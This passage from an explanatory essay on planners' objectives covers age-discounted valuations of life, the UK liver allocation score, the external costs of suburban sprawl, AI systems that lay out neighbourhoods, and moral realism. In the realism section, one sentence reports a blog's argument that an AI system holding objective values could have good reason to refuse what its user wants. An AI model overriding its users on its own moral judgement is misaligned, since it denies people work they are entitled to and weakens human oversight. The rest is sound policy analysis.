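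Critics called the 37 per cent difference the "senior death discount". The Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger* reports that older people and environmentalists held a small protest in Los Angeles in April 2003. Older people also objected at a series of public hearings. At one in early May, the agency's head, Christie Whitman, said, "EPA will not, I repeat, not, use age-adjusted analysis in decision making". Age adjustments then largely disappeared from American analyses for two decades.

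The economists Robert Hahn and Scott Wallsten defended the discount with a story about a fire chief who cannot rescue both some toddlers and some elderly people. The Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors* answered that a real fire chief would have enough pumps for both, and that the town would be outraged if he didn't. This is a fair point about a single fire, but it doesn't help a planner who must decide how many pumps to buy and what to give up for them.

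The discount was also milder than the protests suggest. If the people in programme A count as over 70, A is worth $230 million at the agency's figures and programme B $148 million, so the planner would still choose A. It would choose B only if the older lives were discounted by more than 60 per cent. The European method, which attracted much less anger, reverses the ranking.

Age also did not explain most of the difference between the agency's two estimates. The agency put the benefits of Clear Skies at $93 billion in the version without the discount and $11 billion in the version with it, barely twice the programme's cost. Even if everyone whose death was prevented had been over 70, valuing each life at $3.7 million would have raised the lower total only to about $17.7 billion. Less than $7 billion of the $82 billion gap therefore came from treating older people differently. The rest came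 from a lower value for people of all ages and from other assumptions.

Environmental groups had good reason to object to the lower total, whatever they thought about age. In *Cheapening the Value Of Life*, NRDC, one of the largest of these groups, worried that even an alternative analysis would give industry grounds to challenge the rules. It also complained that the administration had moved the discount into a "sensitivity" analysis for a rule on diesel engines while claiming to have dropped it.

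### The liver score

Almost the opposite happened in the British dispute over donated livers. Officials introduced a score to gain more years of life, but it gave lower priority to the patients who might gain the most years.

Before 2018, UK transplant centres received livers from their own regions and chose recipients mainly by how ill they were. The National Health Service (NHS) then adopted a national list for livers from donors who had died of brain injury. NHS Blood and Transplant expected the change to produce more life-years from the available livers and fewer deaths among people waiting, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme*. The Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) ranks most adult patients on the list. It uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*.

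When a liver becomes available, the algorithm makes two predictions for each patient and subtracts one from the other:

TBS = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. Both predictions count only survival over the next five years. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues attribute this limit to convenience, as the follow-up data readily available to the developers covered only five years.

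Two invented patients show what the limit does.

| | Aged 65 | Aged 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Years without a transplant | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| Years with a transplant | 12 | 35 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 11.25 | 32.5 |
| Gain within five years | 4.25 | 2.5 |

The younger patient stands to gain almost three times as many years, but 30 of them fall outside the five-year limit. Within the limit, the patients' scores differ only because of how long each could survive without the liver, and the younger patient scores lower because they could survive longer. The limit therefore puts young people at a disadvantage in liver allocation, whereas in the three-programme example it only ignored their extra years.

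The limit also undermines the purpose of having two predictions. About 85 per cent of patients survive five years after a transplant, so the first prediction is about 4.5 years for most groups. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the score therefore mostly measures how soon patients would die without a transplant, although its designers justified it as a way to account for survival afterwards.

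A patient group pointed out the problem in 2015, three years before the scheme began. In its official response, which Narayanan and colleagues reproduce, the group warned that capping survival at five years "in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". It added that younger patients who die lose more expected years of life, and that a long wait can damage a young person's career and prospects of a family. The first two points follow from the arithmetic, but the third is a claim about fairness that even an accurate forecast of survival would leave out.

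### The 2024 findings

In a 2024 study in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*, Attia, Webb and colleagues measured the effect of age on patients' scores. They combined representative synthetic data with records from 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh whose liver disease was severe enough for the UK transplant waiting list. Patients aged 60 or over scored nearly twice as high as those aged 25 to 49, although they were no sicker on the usual measures.

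| Median, in days | 60 and over | 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

The two age groups differ by 598 days in predicted survival without a transplant but by only 26 days with one. Some older patients could score high enough to expect a liver even when their disease was too mild for the waiting list, while many younger patients needed severe, highly urgent disease to reach the same score. The American system and Eurotransplant, which serves several European countries, did not rank patients by age in this way.

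Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, no matter how ill they were. The Edinburgh data support a less absolute version of that claim. Factors other than age also caused long waits. agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times* notes that younger patients already waited longer before the algorithm existed.

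### The case for the score

The scheme's defenders can point out that deaths among waiting patients fell significantly in its first two years. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, reports this fall. It also reports that patients' survival from the day they joined the list improved and that survival after transplants did not suffer. The researchers had first simulated allocating livers by survival on the list, by survival after a transplant, and by the difference between the two. They chose the last method after comparing deaths and life-years.

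It is sensible to judge a liver transplant scheme by patients' survival from the time they join the waiting list. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* explains that the UK does this instead of looking only at people who receive a liver. If only recipients counted, a scheme could improve its results by transplanting the healthiest patients and letting the rest die waiting. Attia and colleagues also acknowledge that death rates became equal across age groups after the change, which suggests that the old system had failed older patients.

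A younger patient who can survive two years without a transplant may live long enough to get a later liver, while an older one who can survive only nine months may not. If the planner gives the first liver to the older patient and another to the younger patient a year later, both live. A planner that considered only total years gained might let the older patient die unnecessarily. This is the best argument for the score, but it holds only if the younger patient eventually gets a liver. If new older patients keep joining the list ahead of them, younger patients have to wait until they are dangerously ill.

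Later figures make the gain in survival look smaller. NHS Blood and Transplant's October 2025 *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Under the new scheme that share has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent, compared with 10 to 11 per cent before. Survival one year after a transplant did not differ significantly between the periods.

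None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the score. The UK adopted a national list at the same time, so livers could be sent to very ill patients in regions that had few donors. Covid-19 then disrupted transplants, and hospitals started to use machines that preserve livers outside the body. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the national list or a better measure of urgency accounts for the improvement. If either explanation is right, the NHS could keep most of the benefit without a five-year limit.

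### Two ways to repair it

In its first three years, the NHS algorithm rarely offered livers to patients with liver cancer, because it predicted that they would survive longer than otherwise identical patients without cancer. The NHS tried to correct this by updating the score in October 2022. In May 2023 officials also removed the effect of already being in hospital, but they kept the five-year limit.

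In March 2025 the British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) asked patients to contribute to a wider review. Seven patient organisations sent a joint response in April, published in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). PSC Support represents people with a disease of the bile ducts that often appears in their twenties or thirties. The groups accepted that fewer people had died waiting, but they asked for a new look at the weighting of age, more emphasis on years beyond the fifth, and consideration of quality of life. One patient, who received a transplant at 39 after waiting more than three years, described the later part of the wait as existing rather than living.

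The review's draft recommendations were somewhat different. As PSC Support's *NLOS* describes them in September 2025, they included a score that reflects need, with measures of quality of life, and an appeals process. Age would no longer count as an unadjusted variable. By December, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* (2025), the review was complete, and Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the 2024 study, was to lead its implementation with Lisa Mumford.

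The score could be changed to count a patient's whole future, or to measure only need, meaning how severe the disease is. Either change would help younger patients compared with the current score. Counting the whole future would put the 35-year-old in the table well ahead of the 65-year-old, because younger patients have more years to gain. Measuring only severity would give two equally ill patients equal priority whatever their ages, so younger patients would no longer be made to wait because they are more resilient.

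Nor would a longer horizon necessarily put the youngest patients first. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares patients who received a transplant with those who did not, over a period that also has a limit but is much longer than five years. The average gain was

- 4.9 years for ages 18 to 29
- 6.4 years for ages 30 to 49
- 6.3 years for ages 50 to 69
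- 3.7 years for ages 70 and over.

The youngest group gained less than people in their fifties and sixties, partly because its members survived longer without a transplant. Following everyone until death might change this order, but the result still gives reason not to assume that the patient with the most years ahead always benefits most from a particular liver.

### What evidence could settle

The rules ranked the three programmes differently even though all the facts were given. No further research on those 180 people could settle whether a planner should choose A or B. In the liver dispute, by contrast, people disagree about facts as well as values.

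One factual question is how long patients would survive without a transplant. Attia and colleagues warn that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may distort the predictions. Patients leave the data when they receive a liver, and the sickest often leave first, so waiting may look safer than it is. Longer follow-up and better statistical methods could reduce this error. Researchers could also simulate a national list that ranks patients only by the severity of their disease. If that list prevented as many deaths as the benefit score, the score's defenders would lose their best evidence.

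Other disagreements would remain even if predictions were perfect. Trivedi said that younger patients found the system unfair because many had been born with liver disease or developed it as children, whereas older patients more often had diseases linked to drinking and other choices. Researchers can establish how often that is true, but their findings would not settle whether a patient who drank has a weaker claim to a liver. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* considers a related proposal to predict patients' behaviour because it affects how much they benefit from a transplant. A planner could then give a heavy drinker a lower score without blaming anyone, but the patient would still miss out on the liver, and reasonable people could think that wrong.

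Evidence about public opinion has a more limited use. If most people thought that one 30-year-old should count for more than 2.5 people aged 70, a democratic planner would have a reason to choose B, though this would not prove the majority right. Nor would it help the planner decide about C, where the same majority might give less weight to disabled people.

The easiest fact to establish about a rule is how it affects particular people, and planners can do this before they adopt it. Before 2018, the NHS could have published the scores of a few invented patients who were equally ill but of different ages. Doctors and patients would then have known that they were choosing between older and younger people, and could have argued about that choice while it was still easy to change.

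## Whether suburban sprawl is an external cost, and how large

The family in the earlier example gained $2,000 a year, after its own costs, by moving to a suburb and driving 8,000 more miles. The move was a net loss if each extra mile cost other people more than 25 cents. A planner needs to know the actual cost per mile to tax such moves or decide how far a city should spread. Researchers can measure parts of it, but the rest depends on the value of an hour of someone's time, a tonne of carbon emissions or an empty field, which differs from person to person.

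### What counts as sprawl

Researchers disagree about what "sprawl" means. Reid Ewing (1997), in *Is Los Angeles-Style Sprawl Desirable*, reserved the term for suburbs that lack open space and easy access to other places. He was replying to Gordon and Richardson (1997), who defended suburbs in *Are compact cities a desirable planning goal?*, in the same issue of a planning journal, and preferred to measure sprawl by density. The definition greatly affects which regions count as sprawling. Ewing, Richardson and colleagues (2014), in *Compactness vs. Sprawl Revisited*, mention one study that ranked Portland, Oregon, as the most compact American region and Los Angeles among the most sprawling, and another that roughly reversed them. Los Angeles covers a huge area, but its average density is high.

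In *Urban Sprawl*, the economist Jan Brueckner (2000) argued that cities spread mainly because populations grow, incomes rise and commuting gets cheaper, and that growth purely from these causes is not socially undesirable. His more technical paper with the same main title, Brueckner (2001), defines sprawl as growth beyond what is socially desirable. Sprawl is always bad by that definition, so the question is how much of a city's growth counts as sprawl.

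Growth in land area cannot by itself show whether sprawl is an external cost, or how large that cost is. Between 1970 and 1990, metropolitan Chicago's area grew by 46 per cent and its population by only 4 per cent, which critics cite as proof that it spread too far. But people also became richer and wanted more space. In a sample of forty small and medium American urban areas, land area was about 1.5 per cent larger for each 1 per cent of extra income. *Universal Patterns in the Long-term Growth of Urban Infrastructure in U.S. Cities* (2024), which covers 1900 to 2015, also finds more land developed for fewer people and warns of harm to nearby ecosystems. The warning is reasonable, but growth is excessive in Brueckner's sense only if builders and buyers did not bear all of its costs.

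### Which effects are already in the price

Most of the benefits of a suburb go to the family that moves there, which already counted the space, privacy and cheaper housing when it valued the move at $2,000. A planner should not add these benefits a second time, but it must not leave them out either, as it would if it only tried to minimise driving. New suburbs also lower rents elsewhere in the city by adding homes. Tenants gain what landlords lose, so economists usually leave this effect out of the total, like the steelmaker's lost sale.

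The price of land partly reflects the loss of farmland. Builders have to outbid farmers, so land would cost them more if food became scarce. Brueckner dismisses fears for the food supply, as do Gordon and Richardson. But people who enjoy looking at a field pay the farmer nothing for it, so the price omits their loss when the field is built on. The price may also omit harm to people downstream. *Modeling the spatial growth of cities* (2025), a review of research, reports that sprawl increases stormwater runoff and so contributes to flooding.

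Whether newcomers pay for their roads, sewers and schools depends on how a town raises the money. Suppose 900 homes pay $1,000 each a year, and 100 more homes on the edge of town would add $200,000 to the annual bill. If everyone shares the new total equally, each home pays $1,100. Each new home then pays $900 less than the $2,000 it costs to serve, and each existing home pays $100 more than before. Brueckner's remedy is an impact fee, a one-off charge for the infrastructure that a new home requires. He calculated that a school fee for a three-bedroom house in Illinois should be $4,560. In a small town with spare capacity, equal sharing makes newcomers pay more than they cost to serve, and the town grows too little.

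Critics also blame suburbs for weakening social ties. Brueckner suggests a market test for this claim. If people value dense, sociable neighbourhoods enough, developers can make unusually high profits by building them. The test is fair only where zoning allows such neighbourhoods.

### A toll for one commuter

Delay is the easiest external cost to work out. Suppose 2,000 cars an hour use a road into the city, and a trip takes 20 minutes plus 1 minute for every 200 cars. Each trip then takes 30 minutes. One more car adds 0.3 seconds to each of the other 2,000 drivers' trips, a total delay of 10 minutes.

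If an hour is worth $12, a driver's own time costs $6 and the delay to others costs $2. A commuter who values the trip at $7 will drive, because she ignores the $2. She gains $1 and the others lose $2. A Pigouvian tax corrects this by charging her for the delay:

toll = number of other drivers × extra cost to each from one more car

The toll should be less than $2, because each car causes less delay once some drivers have left. Suppose 1,600 people value the trip at $7.20 or more. With 1,600 cars, a trip takes 28 minutes and costs $5.60 in time, and each car delays the others by 8 minutes in total, worth $1.60. A toll of $1.60 brings the full cost to $7.20 and keeps exactly those 1,600 drivers on the road. The commuter who values the trip at $7 takes the train, travels later or moves closer to work.

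The remaining drivers pay $1.60 to save 40 cents' worth of time, so they are worse off unless the government gives the money back. The revenue is $2,560 an hour, more than enough to compensate everyone, including the 400 who stopped driving. Brueckner notes that commuters nevertheless see tolls as a tax increase, and governments seldom impose them. In January 2025, New York began charging most cars $9 to enter the busiest part of Manhattan. The governor had lowered the charge from a planned $15. The law behind it aimed to raise a set amount for public transport, so neither figure was an estimate of the cost of delay.

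Brueckner cites a 1998 estimate by John Calfee and Clifford Winston that puts the congestion toll for American cities at 27 cents a mile if commuting time is valued at half the wage. Calfee and Winston thought a fifth of the wage was more realistic, which lowers the toll to 11 cents. Elsewhere in his paper, Brueckner values commuting time at the full wage, which would roughly double the 27-cent toll.

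Prices have about doubled since 1998, so the two tolls would now be around 54 and 22 cents a mile. If half of the family's 8,000 extra miles are on crowded roads, the delay costs other people $2,160 a year at the higher value of time and $880 at the lower. The higher figure alone makes the move a net loss.

But the family causes this delay by driving on crowded roads, and a city resident driving on the same road causes just as much per mile. Low-density areas may also have fewer crowded roads. Ewing and colleagues report a 2007 study by Matthew Kahn in which workers in sprawling cities commuted 1.8 miles farther each way than workers in compact ones, but their trips took 4.3 minutes less. A toll on busy roads would charge a family only when it drove on them, while a tax on suburban homes would charge it the same whether it commuted on crowded roads every morning or worked from home.

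### A tonne of carbon

The family's extra driving also emits 3.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, at about 400 grams a mile. The social cost of carbon is the total damage, in money, from emitting one more tonne. Economists estimate how that tonne changes temperatures over the next few centuries, what damage this does each year, and what that damage is worth today at a chosen discount rate. The table gives official American figures for a tonne emitted in 2020, in roughly 2020 dollars.

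| Source and whose damages | Discount rate | Per tonne | Family's emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Trump administration, US only | 7% | about $1 | $3 |
| First Trump administration, US only | 3% | about $7 | $22 |
| Biden administration, 2021, worldwide | 3% | $51 | $163 |
| EPA, 2023, worldwide | 2.5% | $120 | $384 |
| EPA, 2023, worldwide | 2% | $190 | $608 |
| EPA, 2023, worldwide | 1.5% | $340 | $1,088 |

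The discount rate matters so much because most of the damage comes late. Damage worth $1,000 that occurs a century from now counts as $138 today at 2 per cent a year, $52 at 3 per cent and a little over $1 at 7 per cent. Science and modelling matter too, but less. With the rate held at 2.5 per cent, the estimate rose from $76 in 2021 to $120 in 2023, while lowering the rate from 2.5 to 1.5 per cent nearly tripled it.

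Economists often build the rate from two parts:

discount rate = δ + e × g

Here δ is the rate at which a planner discounts future welfare just because it is in the future, and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The number e, also used to set distributional weights, is included because people who will be richer get less from an extra dollar. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used a δ of 0.1 per cent, an e of 1 and growth of 1.3 per cent, which gives a discount rate of 1.4 per cent. William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate, used a δ of 1.5 per cent, an e of 2 and growth of about 2 per cent, which gives 5.5 per cent.

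Stern thought it wrong to count people for less because they will be born later. Nordhaus wanted the discount rate to match the returns that people actually demand on investments, since a planner who ignores those returns may spend money on climate that would have done more for future people elsewhere. This argument is strong if the money would otherwise be invested for future people, but weaker if people alive today would spend it. A planner that raises the parameter e to favour the poor within one generation also gives less weight to later generations if they are richer.

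Counting only damage within the United States reduces the figure to about a seventh at a discount rate of 3 per cent. One argument for doing so is that American taxpayers bear the cost of American rules. The usual reply is that if every country ignored the harm it did abroad, all of them would emit too much, and Americans would suffer from other countries' emissions. A planner may also think that a flood in Bangladesh counts as much as one in Louisiana, whatever other countries do. Deciding whether to count damage abroad is the same choice as deciding whether to count the four people across the border whom the safety programme would save.

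Federal agencies no longer generally use any of these figures. An executive order of 20 January 2025 disbanded the group of agencies that had produced the 2021 estimates and withdrew its work. In May 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to stop pricing greenhouse gas emissions unless a law plainly required it. The cost of these emissions is therefore zero in most totals, as is the cost of deaths from fine particles.

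Since 2021 the British government has valued carbon at what it would cost to meet the country's climate targets, instead of estimating the damage from emissions. Its central figure is £241 for a tonne emitted in 2020. This is the shadow price of a limit, so the argument about future people and foreigners becomes part of choosing the target.

The family's total depends on these choices. If it moves to the town where payments for each new home fall $900 short of its infrastructure costs, and time is given the lower value, delay and infrastructure come to $1,780 a year. Adding carbon at $51 brings the total to $1,943, which leaves the move just worthwhile, but with carbon at $190 the total is $2,388 and the move is a net loss.

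### How far the city should spread

In Brueckner's basic model, everyone works in the centre, and the city ends where a household will pay no more for land than a farmer will. If open land also benefits other people, the efficient city ends sooner, where

household's bid = farm rent + value of the open land to everyone else

A simple example shows how far a toll would move the city's edge. Suppose each household uses half an acre and would pay $15,125 a year for it in the centre, less $500 for every mile of distance. A farmer would pay $125 a year for the same land, so the two bids are equal 30 miles out. Each mile of distance means 500 miles of driving a year, so a toll of 11 cents a mile would lower a household's bid by a further $55 per mile of distance. The table adds one external cost at a time and keeps commuters' own costs fixed.

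| External cost | Edge of the city |
|---|---|
| None | 30.0 miles |
| Delay at 11 cents a mile | 27.0 miles |
| Delay at 27 cents a mile | 23.6 miles |
| Carbon at $51 a tonne | 29.4 miles |
| Carbon at $190 a tonne | 27.9 miles |
| Open land at $67 an acre a year | 29.9 miles |
| Open land at $6,900 an acre a year | 23.1 miles |

The example assumes that households who no longer fit move to other towns. In a real city, many would stay and live in taller buildings and on smaller plots. William Wheaton's more realistic simulation, which Brueckner cites, allowed for this. In it, tolls reduced the city's radius from 28.9 to 25.9 miles, about a tenth, and its land area by about a fifth.

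Both values for open land come from surveys in which residents said what they would pay. The lower one comes from a city in Massachusetts. The higher one comes from Boulder, Colorado, where people living within a mile of a 5.5-acre site would together have paid $764,000 to keep it empty, or about $6,900 an acre a year at 5 per cent interest. Brueckner thinks congestion tolls can be computed reliably but does not trust such surveys as a basis for policy. A planner that used the Boulder figure everywhere would assume that people elsewhere care as much about any field as these residents did about one near their homes.

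### Who burdens whom

The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that harms of this kind are reciprocal. The neighbours lose their view if a builder puts houses on a field, but a rule protecting the view means that the builder loses the sale and some families lose the homes they would have lived in. Calling the houses an external cost assumes the neighbours have a right to keep the field empty. Someone who thinks owners have a right to build on their land can call the rule an external cost instead.

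A developer had bid $600,000 for the Boulder site. Suppose he owned it and would accept anything above that amount to leave it empty. If he had the right to build, the neighbours could pay him $700,000 and both sides would gain. If they had the right to an empty field, he would have to offer them at least $764,000 to build, so he would give up. The field stays empty either way, and the right determines only whether the neighbours have to pay. Coase stressed that this result depends on bargaining being easy. Here, each neighbour would be tempted to let the others pay, and the families who might have lived on the site could not take part because nobody yet knows who they are.

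Who holds the right can also change the outcome, because the gap between what people would pay and what they would accept applies to views as well as to risks. If the neighbours of another field would pay $500,000 to protect it but would want $900,000 to part with it, a builder who stands to gain $600,000 will build if he has the right but not if they do. A planner that sets a Pigouvian tax has the same problem, since the builder would build if the tax were $500,000 but not if it were $900,000. The planner cannot settle which figure to use by surveying the neighbours, because one figure is what they would pay to keep the field and the other is what they would accept to lose it, and both are correct.

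Cities often restrict building with a growth boundary, a line beyond which nobody may build. Brueckner simulated one that cut a city's radius from 30.8 to 15 miles. Homes became smaller and more expensive, and each of the 800,000 households would have needed another $2,942 a year, about 7 per cent of its income, to be as well off as before. Landowners' gains offset only part of this, leaving a net loss of about $1,800 per household. The simulated city had no external costs, so to break even, such a boundary would have to reduce delay, pollution and lost countryside by roughly $1,800 per household. A planner whose distributional weights counted tenants' losses more heavily than landowners' gains would require a larger reduction.

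Edwin Mills, an economist who commented on the paper, objected that a boundary takes value from landowners without paying them, which encourages governments to preserve too much open land. He would have governments buy the land instead. He also observed that people kept out by a town's rules have no say in those rules, because they don't live there. A planner that consulted only current residents would be biased against them in the same way.

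### Preference, subsidy or zoning

Gordon and Richardson argued in 1997 that Americans live in suburbs because they like them. They cited the economist William Fischel's 1985 calculation that if the whole population lived in households of four on an acre each, they would use only 3 per cent of the land in the 48 contiguous states. They denied that subsidies to drivers explained the pattern, since in 1991 governments spent 0.54 cents more per passenger-mile on cars than they collected, compared with 29 cents on public transport. Adding pollution, congestion and free parking in Southern California brought the figure for cars to just over 22 cents.

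This shows that public transport received larger subsidies per mile, but a planner needs to know whether drivers pay for the harm they do. The 22-cent estimate is more than 50 cents in today's prices, twice the figure at which the family's move becomes a net loss. It is too high for most places because it includes Los Angeles parking and the exhaust of cars much dirtier than today's. Someone who accepted every figure in the article could still support both suburbs and a substantial charge for driving, and the article includes favourable comments on road prices that vary with the time of day.

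Ewing replied that sprawl resulted from subsidies and market imperfections, that everyone bore its costs, and that only active planning could cure it. By 2014 his views and Richardson's had moved closer. In their joint paper, they agree that market failures have contributed to sprawl, that builders may supply too few compact neighbourhoods, and that neither sprawl nor compact development is best in all respects. They still disagree about how large the failures are.

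The savings from compact building look real but modest. One national study put them at just under 12 per cent for roads, 7 per cent for water and sewers, and 3 per cent for local public services. The effect on driving is less certain. On average, studies find that people drive only 0.4 per cent less where density is 10 per cent higher, and 2.2 per cent less where they live 10 per cent closer to the city centre. Only one of the nine density studies allowed for the possibility that people who dislike driving choose dense neighbourhoods.

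Forecasts of how much compact development would reduce driving differ about tenfold. A study led by Ewing estimated that it could cut metropolitan driving, and the resulting greenhouse gas emissions, by 12 to 18 per cent in 2050. The National Academy of Sciences expected a cut of 1.3 to 1.7 per cent, or 8 to 11 per cent at the upper bound. Electric cars reduce the carbon emissions that compact development could prevent, but they cause as much traffic delay as other cars.

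Sprawling regions have higher levels of ozone smog, but more people breathe it in compact regions because more of them live where the emissions occur. A planner would therefore prefer compact cities if its objective were to reduce ozone levels, but it might not if the objective were to reduce people's exposure to ozone.

The results of housing preference surveys depend heavily on the alternatives offered. In a 1999 survey by American homebuilders, 83 per cent of respondents preferred a detached house in an outlying suburb to a similarly priced townhouse in the city. In a 2011 survey by the National Association of Realtors, 56 per cent preferred a neighbourhood with mixed housing and shops within walking distance to one with only houses on large lots. The walkable neighbourhood included detached houses, so respondents could choose it without giving one up. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey,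 57 per cent chose larger houses farther apart, even with shops and schools several miles away.

Gordon and Richardson distrust such hypothetical questions and prefer to look at what people buy. But zoning limits what people can buy, and tax law encourages some choices over others. American homeowners pay no tax on the rent they save by owning, and the economist Harvey Rosen estimated that taxing it would reduce their housing consumption by 10 to 20 per cent. But Canada has no tax deduction for mortgage interest, and Gordon and Richardson cite a study that found its cities spreading out at the same rate as American ones.

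Zoning is probably the stronger objection. Many towns ban apartments or set minimum plot sizes, and Mills argued that such rules force cities outwards. In 1997 Gordon and Richardson doubted that zoning reform would have more than a negligible effect, and reported that dense projects had mostly sold slowly where builders could try them. By 2014 they considered regulation a more important cause of sprawl than Ewing did. By then, homes in mixed-use neighbourhoods were selling for 40 to 100 per cent more per square foot than houses in nearby single-use ones, which suggests that some buyers wanted the kind of neighbourhood that zoning had made scarce. A planner could learn more by allowing apartments, charging for crowded roads and observing where people move than by running another survey.

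### AI planners of urban layouts

Researchers have built AI systems that lay out neighbourhoods. Zheng, Lin and colleagues trained one at Tsinghua University in Beijing and described it in *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning* (2023). The system represents a neighbourhood as a network of plots, roads and junctions, and places schools, clinics, offices, shops and parks one at a time. It has about 4,000 possible moves at each of 100 steps, too many to check every plan, so it learns by trial and error which moves tend to lead to good plans. Training took about 72 hours and more than a million trial plans.

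The supplement to *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning* gives the objective for land use as

score = α × Service + Ecology

Service is the share of residential blocks within 15 minutes' walk or cycle ride of a facility, averaged over five needs: education, medical care, work, shopping and entertainment. Ecology measures how much of the neighbourhood benefits from parks and green space. The number α sets the relative weight of the two. If a neighbourhood has no roads, a second stage lays them out and scores them for density and connections.

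The weight α can decide the layout. If one plan scores 0.70 for service and 0.80 for ecology, and another scores 0.60 and 0.95, the planner chooses the second when α is 1 and the first when α is 2. Zheng, Lin and colleagues report that their system can design in different styles, including a "green community" and a "service community". The number of facilities is also an input, and when the team raised it from two of each kind to eight, the facilities spread out more.

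The team compared the planner with eight professional designers on two real neighbourhoods in Beijing. In one, it equalled the best designer on service, scoring 0.71 against an average of 0.64, and beat the best designer on ecology by about 18 per cent. In the other, it beat all eight on both measures. These results are impressive, but the planner had trained on the score used to judge it, and the designers may have cared about other things. A designer would get no credit for putting a school beside a clinic so that parents could make one trip. A school 2 minutes away also counts the same as one 14 minutes away, while one 16 minutes away does not count at all.

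The land-use score contains no rents, building costs, private gardens or car journeys. In both Beijing neighbourhoods the team also kept most or all of the existing housing. The system therefore never weighed a family's wish for space against the delay and emissions that come with it, and could not have shown whether to build a suburb.

Later systems use similar methods with different rewards. *Optimizing Urban Land-Use Through Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a planner for Hangzhou that adjusts land use to reduce carbon emissions. *RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin* (2026) puts the reduction at up to 15 per cent. Its own planner uses the Hangzhou method of gradually changing the mix of land uses in each square of a map, but the reward is the estimated value of ecosystems, with priorities such as connected habitats and protected riverbanks. *Transit-Oriented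 Land Use Planning Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses land use and public transport together.

*Intelli-Planner* (2026) has the broadest objective of these systems. It scores service, ecology, economy, equity and the satisfaction of residents and other interested parties, using language models to simulate these people. This covers more of what people care about, but it requires more weights, and the satisfaction scores may be misleading if the simulated residents are unrealistic.

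A score for equity may also fail to capture what its designer intended. *Note on beneficial AI and urban planning* takes a map of London with a value for each area and rearranges the areas in three ways. All four maps have the same Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, but two of the rearranged ones separate high values sharply from low ones. If the values were incomes, a planner rewarded only for a low Gini coefficient would be indifferent between a mixed city and a segregated one. Its designer could add a penalty for segregation, but would then have to decide how much extra commuting time or rent to accept in order to reduce it.

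## Whether a correct objective exists

Hanley wrote that nobody can demonstrate a single objectively correct answer to how a planner should value lives. It is easy to slide from there to the much stronger claim that no answer is correct. People often run together four different claims:

1. Facts alone do not yield an objective.
2. Nobody can prove an objective correct to every reasonable person.
3. Nobody can know which objective is correct.
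4. No objective is correct.

Each claim follows from the one after it. If no objective is correct, nobody can know which one is. If nobody can know which objective is correct, nobody can prove to others that a particular one is. If nobody can prove an objective to every reasonable person, that objective does not follow from facts alone, because if it did, anyone who accepted the facts could check the reasoning.

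The inferences do not work in the other direction, so each claim needs its own argument. Every reasonable person might accept that pointless suffering is bad, even if no set of facts entails it. A witness can know who broke a window but be unable to convince a jury. An exact number of people were alive at noon on 1 January 1000, although nobody will ever know it.

### Hume's gap

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic argument that facts are not enough. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he noticed that writers on morality would describe how things are and then, without explanation, start to say how they ought to be. The new word "ought" needs a further premise. Suppose someone argues that

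- the safety programme would prevent ten deaths
- the investment would add $60 million of output
- so the planner ought to choose the safety programme.

The conclusion requires the premise that preventing ten deaths matters more than $60 million of output, and w represents that judgement.

Some philosophers reply that moral facts are natural facts. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O, though nobody could have deduced this from the meaning of "water". Goodness might similarly turn out to be whatever allows people to flourish. However, chemists could agree on which liquid they were studying and on what counted as evidence about it, whereas people who disagree about a planner's objective often disagree about what would count as evidence.

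Hume's gap between facts and values therefore shows that a planner needs at least one value premise, but it does not show that the premise is arbitrary. Hume also argued that no number of past sunrises entails that the sun will rise tomorrow, yet few people conclude that predicting a sunrise is arbitrary.

### Realism and anti-realism

Moral realists hold that some value judgements are true whatever anyone thinks of them. A 2017 post on the blog Duck of Minerva applies the distinction between objective and relative values to AI. If values are objective, an AI system could have good reason to refuse what its user wants. If they are relative to people or communities, it can be aligned only with a particular person or community.

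Realists point out that people can disagree about a question that has a correct answer. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated that the Earth was between 20 million and 400 million years old, and many geologists thought it was older. The Earth had a definite age, about 4.5 billion years, though nobody could prove it at the time. A realist can say that there is likewise a correct weight to put on a human life, even if nobody can prove what it is. Someone who demands proof before accepting any value judgement also has to explain why people should accept that demand, since nobody can prove it either.

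Anti-realists think moral disagreement is different. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics* (1977) that moral codes vary because people live in different ways. In his example, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the reverse. He found this more plausible than the idea that most societies have perceived the same moral facts badly.

The case of the three health programmes supports him to some extent. Radioactive dating eventually settled the age of the Earth, but nobody has suggested a measurement that would settle how to rank the programmes.

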